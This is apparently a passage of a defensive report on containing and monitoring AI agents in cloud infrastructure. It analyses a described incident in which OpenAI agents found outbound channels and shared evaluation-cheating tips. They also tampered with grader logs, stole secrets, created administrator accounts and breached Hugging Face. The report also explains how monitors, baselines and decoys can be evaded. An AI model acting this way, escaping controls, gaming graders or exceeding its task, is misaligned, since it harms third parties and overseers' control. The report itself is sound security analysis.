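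One way to find outbound channels is to map the agent and every service it can reach, with an arrow from A to B wherever A can cause B to send or store something. An outbound channel exists if any chain of arrows leads from the agent to an outside reader. Blocking the agent's own internet access removes one arrow, but longer chains, which OpenAI calls "transitive paths", may remain.

A defender should therefore ask whether each permitted service can fetch things from elsewhere at the agent's request, and whether it stores things that others can read. An internal ticket system, for example, can send data out if it emails customers whenever a ticket changes. GitLab (2026) describes a sandbox as a list of things the workload can connect to, each with connections of its own. It advises treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet. This standard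 is hard to meet because many companies patch internal tools more slowly than public ones, but OpenAI's experience suggests that it is right for services that agents use.

### Permitted destinations and permitted operations

An allowlist limits where an agent's traffic can go. It works well when outsiders can't read anything the agent leaves at the permitted destinations, so including a site where anyone can publish makes it much weaker. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com also allows everything its users have put there, yet Docker's "Balanced" setting for agents includes code hosts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains for Codex, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. Such lists save a lot of trial and error, because a software build can fail if one obscure download site is blocked, but they permit far more than downloads.

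*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offering agents make checkable promises about them, backed by a deposit. A user collects from the deposit if the recorded tool calls show a broken promise. The researchers went through nine reported incidents, including the message board in OpenAI's package store, to see which promises would have caught the failures. The agents' notes in the store would not have broken a promise to contact only listed destinations, because the store was on the list, but they would have broken a promise that agents would only read from it.

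Downloading a package and leaving a note use the same destination but are different operations. Agents needed the store only for downloads, so a read-only rule would not have interfered with their work. To check compliance with such a rule, Hua and colleagues would need a record of the repository, the operation and its result, not just of a connection to the package store.

Their method uses only what a tool call records. They note that the method could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that records the destination, but not if the agent opened it inside a shell command. In another of their cases, an OpenAI agent in training uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service because its collaborators couldn't open the local copy. Checking the destination against a list of permitted ones would have exposed the upload, but the current software can't extract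 a destination from arbitrary code.

Destination lists work much better when the tool has a labelled field for the recipient. Hua and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to make an agent send money or private data to an attacker. The rules were mostly lists of permitted recipients. They caught 399 of 427 successful attacks across two models and raised false alarms in 16 of 194 harmless runs. In one false alarm, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the address wasn't on the list. A cloud agent with a command line is closer to the shell case, so these detection rates probably don't apply to it.

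Some products already restrict operations. Codex's cloud version, for example, can limit an agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS web requests, which conventionally read information without changing anything. For encrypted sites, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to see the request type, as *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains for the command-line version.

A service that can interpret an application's requests can control them more precisely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that holds only a limited credential for code changes. A proxy outside the sandbox checks what the agent is sending, including whether it is writing to the configured branch (a separate line of work within a repository), and only then adds the real GitHub credential. Anthropic also logs operations in its cloud environments. The proxy stops the agent from writing to a stranger's repository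 through that route, but if the agent's own repository is public, anything it writes to the permitted branch is public too.

Read-only rules also have a weakness, because a request that is nominally a read can still write data to a site. The agent composes the address in every request, and the receiving site may store it. Some sites also change their contents in response to such requests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned a public wiki into a message board where they shared tips for cheating on evaluation tasks. Reuters then reported in September 2026 that agents had used other outside sites in the same way, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. The researchers who discovered the activity thought OpenAI had probably allowed the agents to search the web for answers but not to post. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the agents were able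 to post.

In a second example, OpenAI restricted the types of requests that agents could make to the package store after the outage in early July. By 8 July, agents had a new message board that stored messages in folder names, so the store evidently still accepted some request that created a folder. It is safer to allow only the few operations an agent needs, and to enforce that limit in the service itself as well as in a filter in front of it.

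A read-only rule is still useful despite these gaps. It removes the easy way to leave a file, and an agent that gets around it has to do something more unusual, which a defender is more likely to notice.

### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

OpenAI's August 2026 report describes how the company is restricting outbound traffic across its research network to a short set of approved destinations and closing alternative routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. High-risk workloads are not allowed to access the internet directly or through another system, but they may use a cached internet service when a particular workflow requires it. Other research workloads may also use that service, and may fetch live pages through it with case-by-case approval from OpenAI.

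High-risk code also has to run behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the wider cluster. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. But if both layers permit traffic to the same package store, and the store has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a way out, the combined protection can't be better than 1 in 100. The second layer adds little unless OpenAI also fixes the services that both layers let through. Its plan does include isolating, restricting or replacing those services.

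Finally, in response to the public load balancers of 19 July, OpenAI is adding controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. An AWS customer could do much the same with a service control policy that denies agents' roles the actions CreateInternetGateway, CreateNatGateway, CreateRoute, CreateVpcPeeringConnection and AuthorizeSecurityGroupEgress, as well as the load balancers and public addresses that the earlier policy denies. It should also deny ModifyVpcEndpoint, because an agent that can rewrite an endpoint's policy can remove the limit on its own uploads.

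An agent's session should be able to narrow its network access but never widen it. OpenAI applies this principle to the agents it hosts for customers. An administrator's template sets the network policy, and the settings for an individual session can't widen it.

These measures address the routes the agents used, so there is good reason to expect them to help, but the evidence that they work is limited. OpenAI describes several as still under way, and in late August it said that some research workloads were resuming under the new controls while others needed further upgrades. It also plans to use its own models to test the boundaries continuously, which seems wise because agents found the original gaps.

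### Measuring and reading the traffic

Permitted connections still need monitoring, and OpenAI's plan includes detection based on traffic volume and on signs that data is leaving. Volume inspection measures how much a machine sends to each destination. Suppose the test-web-service server normally sends 50 megabytes a day to outside addresses, and the company sets an alert at 500 megabytes. Copying out a two-gigabyte database would trigger the alert, but sending a thousand AWS long-term keys would not. At 60 characters each, the keys total about 60 kilobytes, or roughly 0.1% of a normal day's traffic.

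Volume inspection is therefore good at catching bulk copying but nearly useless for secrets, because much of the data that matters is small. In OpenAI's own example, a hidden instruction in a bug report makes the agent send an outsider the description of the latest code change, which may be a single sentence. The notes in the package store were also short. The volume of activity there did eventually expose the agents, through the store's outage, but most of that traffic stayed inside OpenAI's network, so a count at the internet boundary would have missed it.

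Content inspection searches the contents of traffic for things like text in the format of a cloud key or passages from a confidential file. This requires readable text, and almost all web traffic is encrypted. Without decrypting the traffic, an inspector can still see the addresses, the timing, the amount of data and usually the site's name. That is sometimes enough to raise suspicion, as when UK AISI noticed its agents because data was leaving through Tor.

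To read more, a company can have its proxy decrypt the traffic. The proxy poses as the destination, reads the request, and encrypts it again before sending it on. As Vaughan explains, this requires installing the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept it. Some programs still accept only the real site's certificate, so they stop working. The proxy also has access to every password and file that passes through it, which makes it an attractive target.

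Decryption removes only the encryption that the connection adds. If the agent has compressed or encrypted a file before sending it, inspection finds no recognisable pattern. Blocking all such data would also block ordinary software packages and backups. Inspection can also miss paraphrased material, since an agent can describe a confidential design in new words that match no stored passage.

Research on this problem is sparse. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey deals mainly with egress. Its system controls how much detail an agent's outgoing messages contain, based on what the task requires, instead of searching for forbidden strings. A hotel booking might require the dates of a trip but not the reason for it. In hundreds of simulated attacks, the system substantially reduced leaks without making the agents worse at their tasks. The approach is promising for messages between agents,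 but deciding how much detail a software upload requires is likely to be harder.

### What cutting access costs

Blocking outbound traffic removes the need to inspect it, but it can defeat the purpose of the work. According to OpenAI, UK AISI left the internet open in its July tests partly to bring conditions closer to those a human attacker would face. A test without internet access might have understated what the models could do.

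Cutting access can also make an ordinary task impossible. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package store. The attempt failed but left a file in the store, four days before the first note. The agent was at fault for trying, but blocking an agent from finishing its task evidently creates a risk too. Whoever cuts off access should check that the task can still be done and give the agent a way to report when it can't be.

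The usual reply is that cached copies are enough for most work. A coding agent mostly needs software packages and documentation, which a company can store in advance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a variant in which Codex's cloud environment has network access while it installs what the job requires, then goes offline by default before the agent starts work. OpenAI sells Codex with this default, which suggests that many programming jobs can be done this way. However, the default doesn't show how many, and customers can turn access back on.

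A web cache can give agents an outbound channel if it passes live requests to outside sites. OpenAI's agents used a cache that did this to set up their Hugging Face relays in May. Fetching missing pages on demand makes a cache more useful, but it also lets an agent influence what the cache sends to outside sites. A cache that answers only from copies made in advance doesn't give agents this channel. If an agent needs a page that isn't stored, a person or a separate program can review the request and add the page.

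Cached copies don't help with work on live systems. The test-web-service agent has to send requests to AWS to deploy anything. It doesn't need the rest of the internet, so the company could install its packages beforehand, route its AWS requests through private endpoints that allow access only to the company's own resources, and block all other outbound traffic. An agent that researches current prices or answers customers' emails can't work under such tight limits. The company has more control over what that kind of agent can read than over what it sends, so keeping confidential files and credentials out of its environment will protect them better than any outbound filter.

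## Detecting unusual activity and deciding what to do about an alert

The limits described so far still leave an agent room to do things nobody wanted, and a cloud account's logs hold thousands of ordinary requests for each unwanted one. Fixed rules catch only the acts their authors thought of, so anomaly detection is meant to catch the rest by comparing an agent's new activity with a baseline. Someone must then decide what to do about each alert. During the OpenAI incident, monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and agents carried on after all three.

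### How software learns a baseline

The simplest baseline is a list of past activity. Elastic's rule *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP*, for example, raises an alert when a long-term key makes a successful request from an IP address that hasn't appeared with that key during the rule's lookback period.

A more detailed baseline also counts how often things happen. Suppose the company has used the test-web-service agent's role for a year of similar deployments, and the log holds 10,000 of its requests. One way to score a new request is

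score = −log₂ [ (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *k*) ]

where *n* is how often the role has made that kind of request, *N* is the total number of past requests, and *k* is the number of kinds the software allows for, here 100. The fraction estimates how likely the request is, and the logarithm turns small likelihoods into high scores. Adding one to each count keeps a request that has never happened before from getting a likelihood of zero.

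| Request | Times seen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a file | 9,700 | 0.06 |
| Read a file | 250 | 5.3 |
| Create a bucket | 50 | 7.6 |
| Create a long-term key | 0 | 13.3 |

With an alert threshold of 10, the long-term key raises an alert but the second bucket doesn't. The second bucket gets the same score as the first because the role creates buckets fairly often and the score doesn't depend on whether this job needed it.

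Research systems use more of each log entry. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) turns CloudTrail entries into features for a model to learn from. One feature is the error code, because a request refused for lack of permission matters more to a defender than a badly formed one. Another marks client software that appears less than once an hour on average. The study also finds that organisations with good security habits have very different logs from others, so a baseline learned at one company may fit another badly.

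*ProvAgent* (2026) compares each identity's activity with that identity's own normal behaviour. It collects audit logs of harmless activity in a controlled environment and converts each identity's behaviour into points in a mathematical space. It treats the area around those points as normal for that identity. A deployment agent that started behaving like an administrator would fall outside its own area, even if every request was normal for an administrator.

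### Why agents strain a baseline

A backup script makes much the same requests every night, but an agent may set up a web service on Monday, move a database on Tuesday and investigate a bill on Wednesday. Each job brings requests the agent's role has never made before. If the company widens its baseline of normal activity to cover them all, almost nothing will look unusual. It can keep a separate baseline for each kind of job, but each will be based on fewer examples.

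A baseline can also include the behaviour it should help detect. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) lists two weaknesses of learned detectors: normal activity changes until the old baseline no longer fits, and activity that keeps recurring comes to be classified as normal. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to its package store on 20 April, so a baseline learned in May or June could have included such files as routine activity.

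New model versions cause sudden changes in agents' behaviour. A machine learning engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested watching for shifts in which tools an agent uses, such as fewer operations that save work and a sustained rise in code execution. These shifts could indicate a rogue agent, but a new version might just test its code more often. The interviewees also pointed out that one vendor's agent may work for hundreds of organisations, so a change to it can affect all of them. A company can make these shifts easier to interpret by recording the model version in the session name and running each new version on standard jobs in a test account first.

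Behaviour alone is a poor way to identify AI agents when other programs behave the same way. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for unapproved agents on Windows computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They ran 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads five times on one workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checked the identity of the software and the remote service, flagged none. It detected every agent in most runs, but it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

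The test was small and involved no cloud logs, but the same problem arises in those logs because a coding agent and a deployment script can send identical requests. Giving the agent its own role, as AWS recommends, lets the software compare the agent's activity with its own past activity instead of with a mixture of activity from people, scripts and other agents.

### Speed and sequence

Some AI-assisted intruders stand out by their speed. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses CloudTrail to reconstruct an intrusion involving eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The requests in the title's burst came about two and a half milliseconds apart. Elastic built two detections to catch the intrusion, which it calls "AI-run".

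The intrusion involved CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for testing defences, which Microsoft also linked to a break-in at an internet provider. *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Microsoft found AI assisted parts of the break-in but stopped short of calling it fully autonomous. The intruders were reading subscriber records within seven minutes. When direct outbound connections failed, they built an internal relay within minutes.

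A burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds must come from a program, but that program could be an ordinary script. Elastic's rule *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* detects bursts of requests that list or describe an account's contents, and Elastic rates its severity as only "low". Elastic warns that inventory tools, deployment pipelines and security scanners can all trigger it. A careful coding agent that checks what already exists before building anything would also trigger it. Speed is a better signal on a role that only people should use, because a burst there suggests that a program has obtained someone's credentials.

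The order of requests can reveal more than their speed. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an intruder who took a read-only key from a public bucket and used it to look through stored secrets, system settings, storage, functions and other services. Any one of those requests could be routine, but there is no obvious reason for a role that deploys one web service to make all of them.

Elastic considers alerts on sequences of events easier to evade than alerts on single outcomes, such as a process collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination. It recommends keeping alerts for those outcomes on even when an approved agent is responsible. Hugging Face's responders noticed habits that suggested an autonomous agent, such as repeating actions that had already succeeded and following skilled moves with malformed commands. Elastic treats these habits as background for an investigation,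 which seems right because they show only that an agent is working, and in some accounts agents work every day.

### Why most alerts can be false

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on how rare the problem is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a company logs 200,000 events a day, of which 2 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. Then

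precision = (2 × 0.95) / (2 × 0.95 + 199,998 × 0.001) = 1.9 / 201.9 ≈ 0.9%

The company gets about 200 false alerts a day and fewer than two real ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours of work a day. Catching every harmful event would raise the share of alerts that are real to only about 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for half the alerts to be real.

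Requiring two signals raises precision. If a second check confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, the company is left with 1.7 real alerts and 2 false ones a day, a precision of 46%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A new deployment tool can break that assumption by making unfamiliar requests from an unfamiliar address, so that both checks are wrong at once.

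Another remedy is to alert only on acts the agent never needs. For the test-web-service agent, these include creating users, long-term keys and public load balancers. Suppose half the harmful events are acts of this kind, and an engineer using the agent's role by hand causes one false alarm every five days. Over ten days, the two approaches compare like this:

| | Detector covering everything | Alerts only on acts the agent never needs |
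|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,019 | 12 |
| Harmful events caught | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 83% |

The broad detector would have flagged nine harmful events that the narrow alerts miss, but a team can investigate all 12 narrow alerts properly. It makes sense for the narrow alerts to wake someone up and for the broad detector's output to go into a daily review. If the agent's policy already denies these acts, the alerts should cover refused attempts too.

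*AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User*, a narrow rule published by Elastic, alerts when anyone adds an access key or a console password to a user whose name begins with "BedrockAPIKey-". Elastic knows of no standard workflow that does this, so it expects almost no false alarms, though that expectation is not based on a measured rate.

AWS has made such alerts easier to set up. A notice of 1 September 2026, copied in IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*, introduces ready-made rules in GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, for actions that are routine in one account but suspicious in another. Customers can first run a rule in a trial mode that counts how many alerts it would have produced, but someone still has to check how many of those indicate real threats.

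The result also depends on what the company counts as harmful. The benchmark Rashidi cites suggests that unrequested actions can be common when an agent's instructions don't state the authorised scope. A detector that flags every unauthorised action could then have high precision because there would be many to find, but many of its alerts might concern harmless actions.

Harmful acts also stop being rare when many agents learn the same method. Willison quotes an outside investigation of the OpenAI incident, which found that tests starting on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, and 700 of those went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose there were 90,000 agents, and a detector judged each one once with the same error rates as before. It would have flagged 1,140 of the message board's users and about 89 other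 agents, so about 93% of its alerts would have been correct.

### How well a learned detector performs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that learns from an agent's earlier runs and blocks tool calls that don't fit them. The detector is mainly meant to catch prompt injection, in which hostile text in an email or web page redirects the agent.

The detector records where each call's details came from, such as the user's request or an email the agent had read. A classifier trained on past runs uses 17 features of this history to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. In the tests, the detector allowed calls with a probability below 0.33 and blocked those at 0.66 or above. For calls in between, it checks sensitive details, such as account numbers, against values from earlier harmless runs. If that check is inconclusive, a language model compares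 the call with what the user asked for.

The main dataset held 5,380 recorded runs by seven agents, of which 3,299 were harmless and 2,081 contained a successful attack. On average across the agents, the detector blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. Only 3.1% of the calls needed a decision from the language model. Results were worse for the GitHub and shopping agents, whose legitimate work often uses details from text that outsiders wrote. On two existing benchmarks, the detector blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed about 95% of harmless runs.

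These are good results, but 39% of the runs in the main dataset contained an attack. If only one run in 10,000 contained an attack in ordinary use, the same error rates would produce about 360 wrong blocks and one correct block per 10,000 runs, a precision of 0.3%. Each wrong block would interrupt someone's work.

To recognize injected actions, the detector relies heavily on finding some detail that came from text the attacker could write. An agent that creates a spare key on its own initiative leaves no such trace. The test results are therefore better evidence about hijacked agents than about agents like OpenAI's, which exceeded their tasks without an outside attacker. The results also come from tool calls in a benchmark, so they don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms on agents' activity in cloud logs.

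### Decoys

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but has no legitimate use. The company creates a user with no permissions, makes a key for it, and leaves the key in a file that an intruder or a straying agent might open. If anyone tries the key, CloudTrail records the key's identifier and the company gets an alert. Since no task needs the key, almost every alert deserves attention. The main exceptions are alerts triggered by security scanners that test any key they find.

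A decoy can expose an agent very quickly. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes an AI agent that attempted an intrusion into MadPot, AWS's network of decoy systems, with almost no human help. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the decoy posed as a server that gives models tools, one of which appeared to hand out cloud credentials. The agent picked out that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and had tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions without a syntax error, so a defender relying on malformed commands like those seen at Hugging Face would have missed it.

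Decoys would probably have been useful at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents listed and read 956 secrets from the company's cloud store of passwords and keys. A fake secret among them could have raised one alert when an agent read it and a second if an agent tried to use it. OpenAI now plans to use tripwires based on deception.

An alert from a decoy still needs an explanation, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts investigating when someone touches a decoy. It takes the principal, source address, times and error codes from the alert, looks up related CloudTrail entries, and traces temporary credentials back to the long-lived identity behind them. It also checks the bucket's security settings and draws a graph of how the events connect. The cloud permissions it needs are read-only, so it can't create cloud resources.

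Decoys don't help detect an agent that misuses only its own access. For example, the test-web-service agent could create the second bucket without touching a decoy. A capable agent might also learn to recognise decoys. Tracebit, which sells decoys, has built an automated test range in AWS to try different kinds on advanced AI agents and score whether each technique stops an agent or only slows it down.

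### Comparing an agent's reasons with the log

The stated reasoning in an agent's transcript may help with the second bucket. For every creation in the audit log, software can find the matching step in the transcript and ask another model whether the reason given there follows from the engineer's instruction. Three results call for a closer look:

- The log contains a creation that the transcript never mentions.
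- The transcript describes something different from what the log shows, such as a private bucket that is actually public.
- The two agree, but the task doesn't support the reason.

If the agent wrote that it was copying the files in case the upload failed, the engineer can resolve the alert in a few seconds. The stated reason may be false, but it gives the engineer something specific to check.

In the OpenAI incident, the company found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automatic graders wouldn't notice cheating, and that they wrote about this unusually openly in their reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports attempts to tamper with logs, as part of a multi-day effort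 to make the scorer accept cheats. Future models may write less openly about what they are doing, which would make the comparison less useful.

### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

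Port sweeps are common in hacking tests, so the evaluation seemed to explain the alert. The responders had established who was responsible, but they still needed to ask whether the people who set the test would have permitted a sweep of OpenAI's own research network. Agents first ran one of their own plug-ins inside the package store on 29 June, more than a day after the alert. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have prevented that, and perhaps the outage a week later.

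The response of 5 July was much stronger. After the outage, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the compromised store offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running by 01:16 the next morning, without the shared credential or the weakness that agents had used to become administrators.

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet through the new store. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents still had tasks that no model had solved and a service they could probe. The leaders responsible for incident response also didn't yet understand the message board's importance. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store at 12:56 on 6 July had been a further warning. An alert on those failures would have come 35 hours before the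 first success.

### The alert of 19 July

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned unusual identity-related requests from roles belonging to the package store. OpenAI's timeline shows what happened before anyone began stopping the evaluation:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets with stolen cloud credentials | 2 hours 40 minutes |
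| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them, but responding late to an alert can evidently put the monitoring tool at risk too.

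Responders may have spent much of those five and a half hours working out what the alert meant, and OpenAI says nothing at the time connected it to Hugging Face. But the responders could have suspended the roles named in the alert before they fully understood it. The downside would have been an interrupted evaluation.

These times come from OpenAI alone. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days, but they focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was outside the investigators' scope.

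All three alerts came on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its responders.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's intruders also moved through its systems over a weekend. The company says in its 16 July notice that its anomaly detection uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and that a combination of signals exposed the break-in. It doesn't say when the first signal appeared or when a person first responded. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker.

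Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Defenders would benefit from choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

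### What containment requires

Suppose the company decides to stop the test-web-service agent. It can start by deleting the long-term key the agent created, but if someone has already used that key to open a role session, the session's temporary credentials keep working until they expire. Deleting the key also leaves the agent's own session open.

AWS customers can end a role's existing sessions by attaching a denial like this one to the role:

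```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T10:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

AWS then refuses every request made with credentials issued for the role before 10:20. Credentials issued later still work, so the company also has to stop the agent from opening a new session. If the agent used this role to assume another role, the company has to add a separate denial to the second role.

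Deleting an agent's accounts may not lock it out. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found a signing key that earlier runs had left in the package store and used it to produce new administrator credentials. They could have done this again after their accounts were deleted. Responders have to replace every secret the agent could have read, including any key that can create other credentials.

Before cleaning up, responders should copy disks, transcripts, logs and, where possible, memory to an account the agent can't reach. Deleting a server first may destroy the only record of what ran on it. In OpenAI's case, the Hugging Face credentials saved from the outside storage account included two that Hugging Face had already replaced after its own break-in. This helped the two companies realise that they might be investigating the same incident.

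Finding everything the agent created takes repeated searches. An investigator starts with the agent's sessions and lists every resource and identity created in them and every role those sessions assumed. The investigator then searches for what those identities did, and repeats the process until nothing new turns up. The cloud's audit log doesn't cover some objects, such as accounts in a package store or on another company's platform, so these need separate searches.

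A list can easily be incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models involved, but on 29 July the company found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut it down too.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded the automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

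Under the rule, continuing requires justification and pausing is the default. On 19 July, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. Even if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03. However, the rule is in OpenAI's plan for monitoring reasoning, and the 19 July alert came from a security tool, so the rule would need to cover both kinds of alert.

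The rule might not have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. The responders that day knew the port sweep was real, but they thought the evaluation explained it. If responders can call an alert a "false positive" because they know which test caused it, the same mistake could happen again. The rule should require someone to confirm that the activity was permitted.

In 30 minutes, an agent working at the pace of the one in AWS's decoy could take about 220 actions. For the most precise alerts, such as the use of a decoy key, software could immediately suspend the agent's session, save its state and cut its outbound access. A person would then have 30 minutes to decide whether to let it resume. Pausing the agent on every alert in the earlier example would interrupt harmless work about 200 times a day, so automatic pauses need highly precise alerts.

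### Would OpenAI have had a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face. The timeline allows a partial test of this claim. The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's internal systems came at 04:38 on 11 July, so more than a day's warning would have required a page before 04:38 on 10 July.

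| Activity a monitor might have flagged | Time (UTC) | Warning before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 days 4 hours |
| An agent writes the first message on the new board | 8 July, 16:01 | 2 days 12 hours |
| Agents store a file in a stranger's outside account | 9 July, 18:59 | 1 day 9 hours |
| Agents share 14 Hugging Face users' tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours |

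The claim is therefore plausible. A monitor could have missed the first two events and still given more than a day's warning by catching the third. The agents were open in their reasoning, which makes this more likely. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a different OpenAI system, which reviews risky tool calls for customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and says that hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour. A monitor should do well on a case its makers know. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's false-alarm rate or which event it would have flagged first. A stronger test would be to run the monitor on all transcripts from an ordinary month, including some incidents its developers had never seen, and publish the number of alerts and how early the correct alerts came.

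A day's warning for Hugging Face could also have been too late for others. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran their own code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Paging someone on the morning of 10 July would have been consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it would have come almost a day after that intrusion.

OpenAI had also received warnings before the one it describes. The alert on 27 June came about two weeks before the breach, and the incident on 5 July came more than five days before it. Both concerned the package store that agents later used to reach Hugging Face. An extra page in July would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the new monitor.

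## Conflicts of interest when the model's developer also runs the infrastructure

OpenAI trained the models that broke into Hugging Face. It also ran the cluster they worked in, kept the logs, employed the staff who advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, and wrote the main public account of the incident. That account may be entirely accurate, but how far outsiders can rely on it depends on both how good OpenAI's monitoring was and what the company stood to lose by finding and publishing bad news.

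### A judgement owed to others

Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others a judgement and also have a secondary interest that could sway it. Suppose a surveyor inspects a house for a buyer, and the seller pays the surveyor a commission if the sale goes through. The surveyor has a conflict of interest even if the report is accurate. The buyer can discover the conflict by reading the contracts, without inspecting the house.

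A surveyor acts in bad faith if they see rot in the roof and deliberately leave it out of the report. An incompetent surveyor misses the rot through lack of skill or care, and might have missed it even without a commission. A conflict of interest makes both more likely. It can also lead a surveyor who would rather not find rot to decide that the ladder isn't worth fetching, and to sincerely believe that the inspection was good enough.

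A host has to judge whether an agent's activity on its infrastructure was authorised, how serious it was and whom to tell. It owes that judgement to the customer and to anyone else whose systems the agent reached. This duty can conflict with the host's interest in making sales, meeting a release date, protecting the value of an investment or avoiding a lawsuit.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a bad decision came from a conflict of interest or an ordinary mistake. The responders on 27 June had a conflict of interest because they worked for the company that wanted the evaluation's results, but they may simply have made a mistake. An internal team had noticed the message board in May, yet the leaders handling the July outage still didn't grasp the board's importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. This looks more like poor internal communication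 than bad faith, but OpenAI is the only source for who knew what.

### Who holds the logs in four arrangements

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and rent out computers. When a customer uses a Gemini agent in Google Cloud, Google is both the developer and the host. It writes the audit log, decides which parts of the log are on by default, and handles the messages between the agent and the model. Google benefits if the customer keeps trusting Gemini, but it also sells a cloud whose logs every customer relies on. The control-plane log records a new storage bucket the same way whether a person, a script or a Gemini agent requested it, so Google would have to tamper with a standard product to leave out Gemini's mistakes. It has much more discretion over how it investigates and describes a fault in the model.

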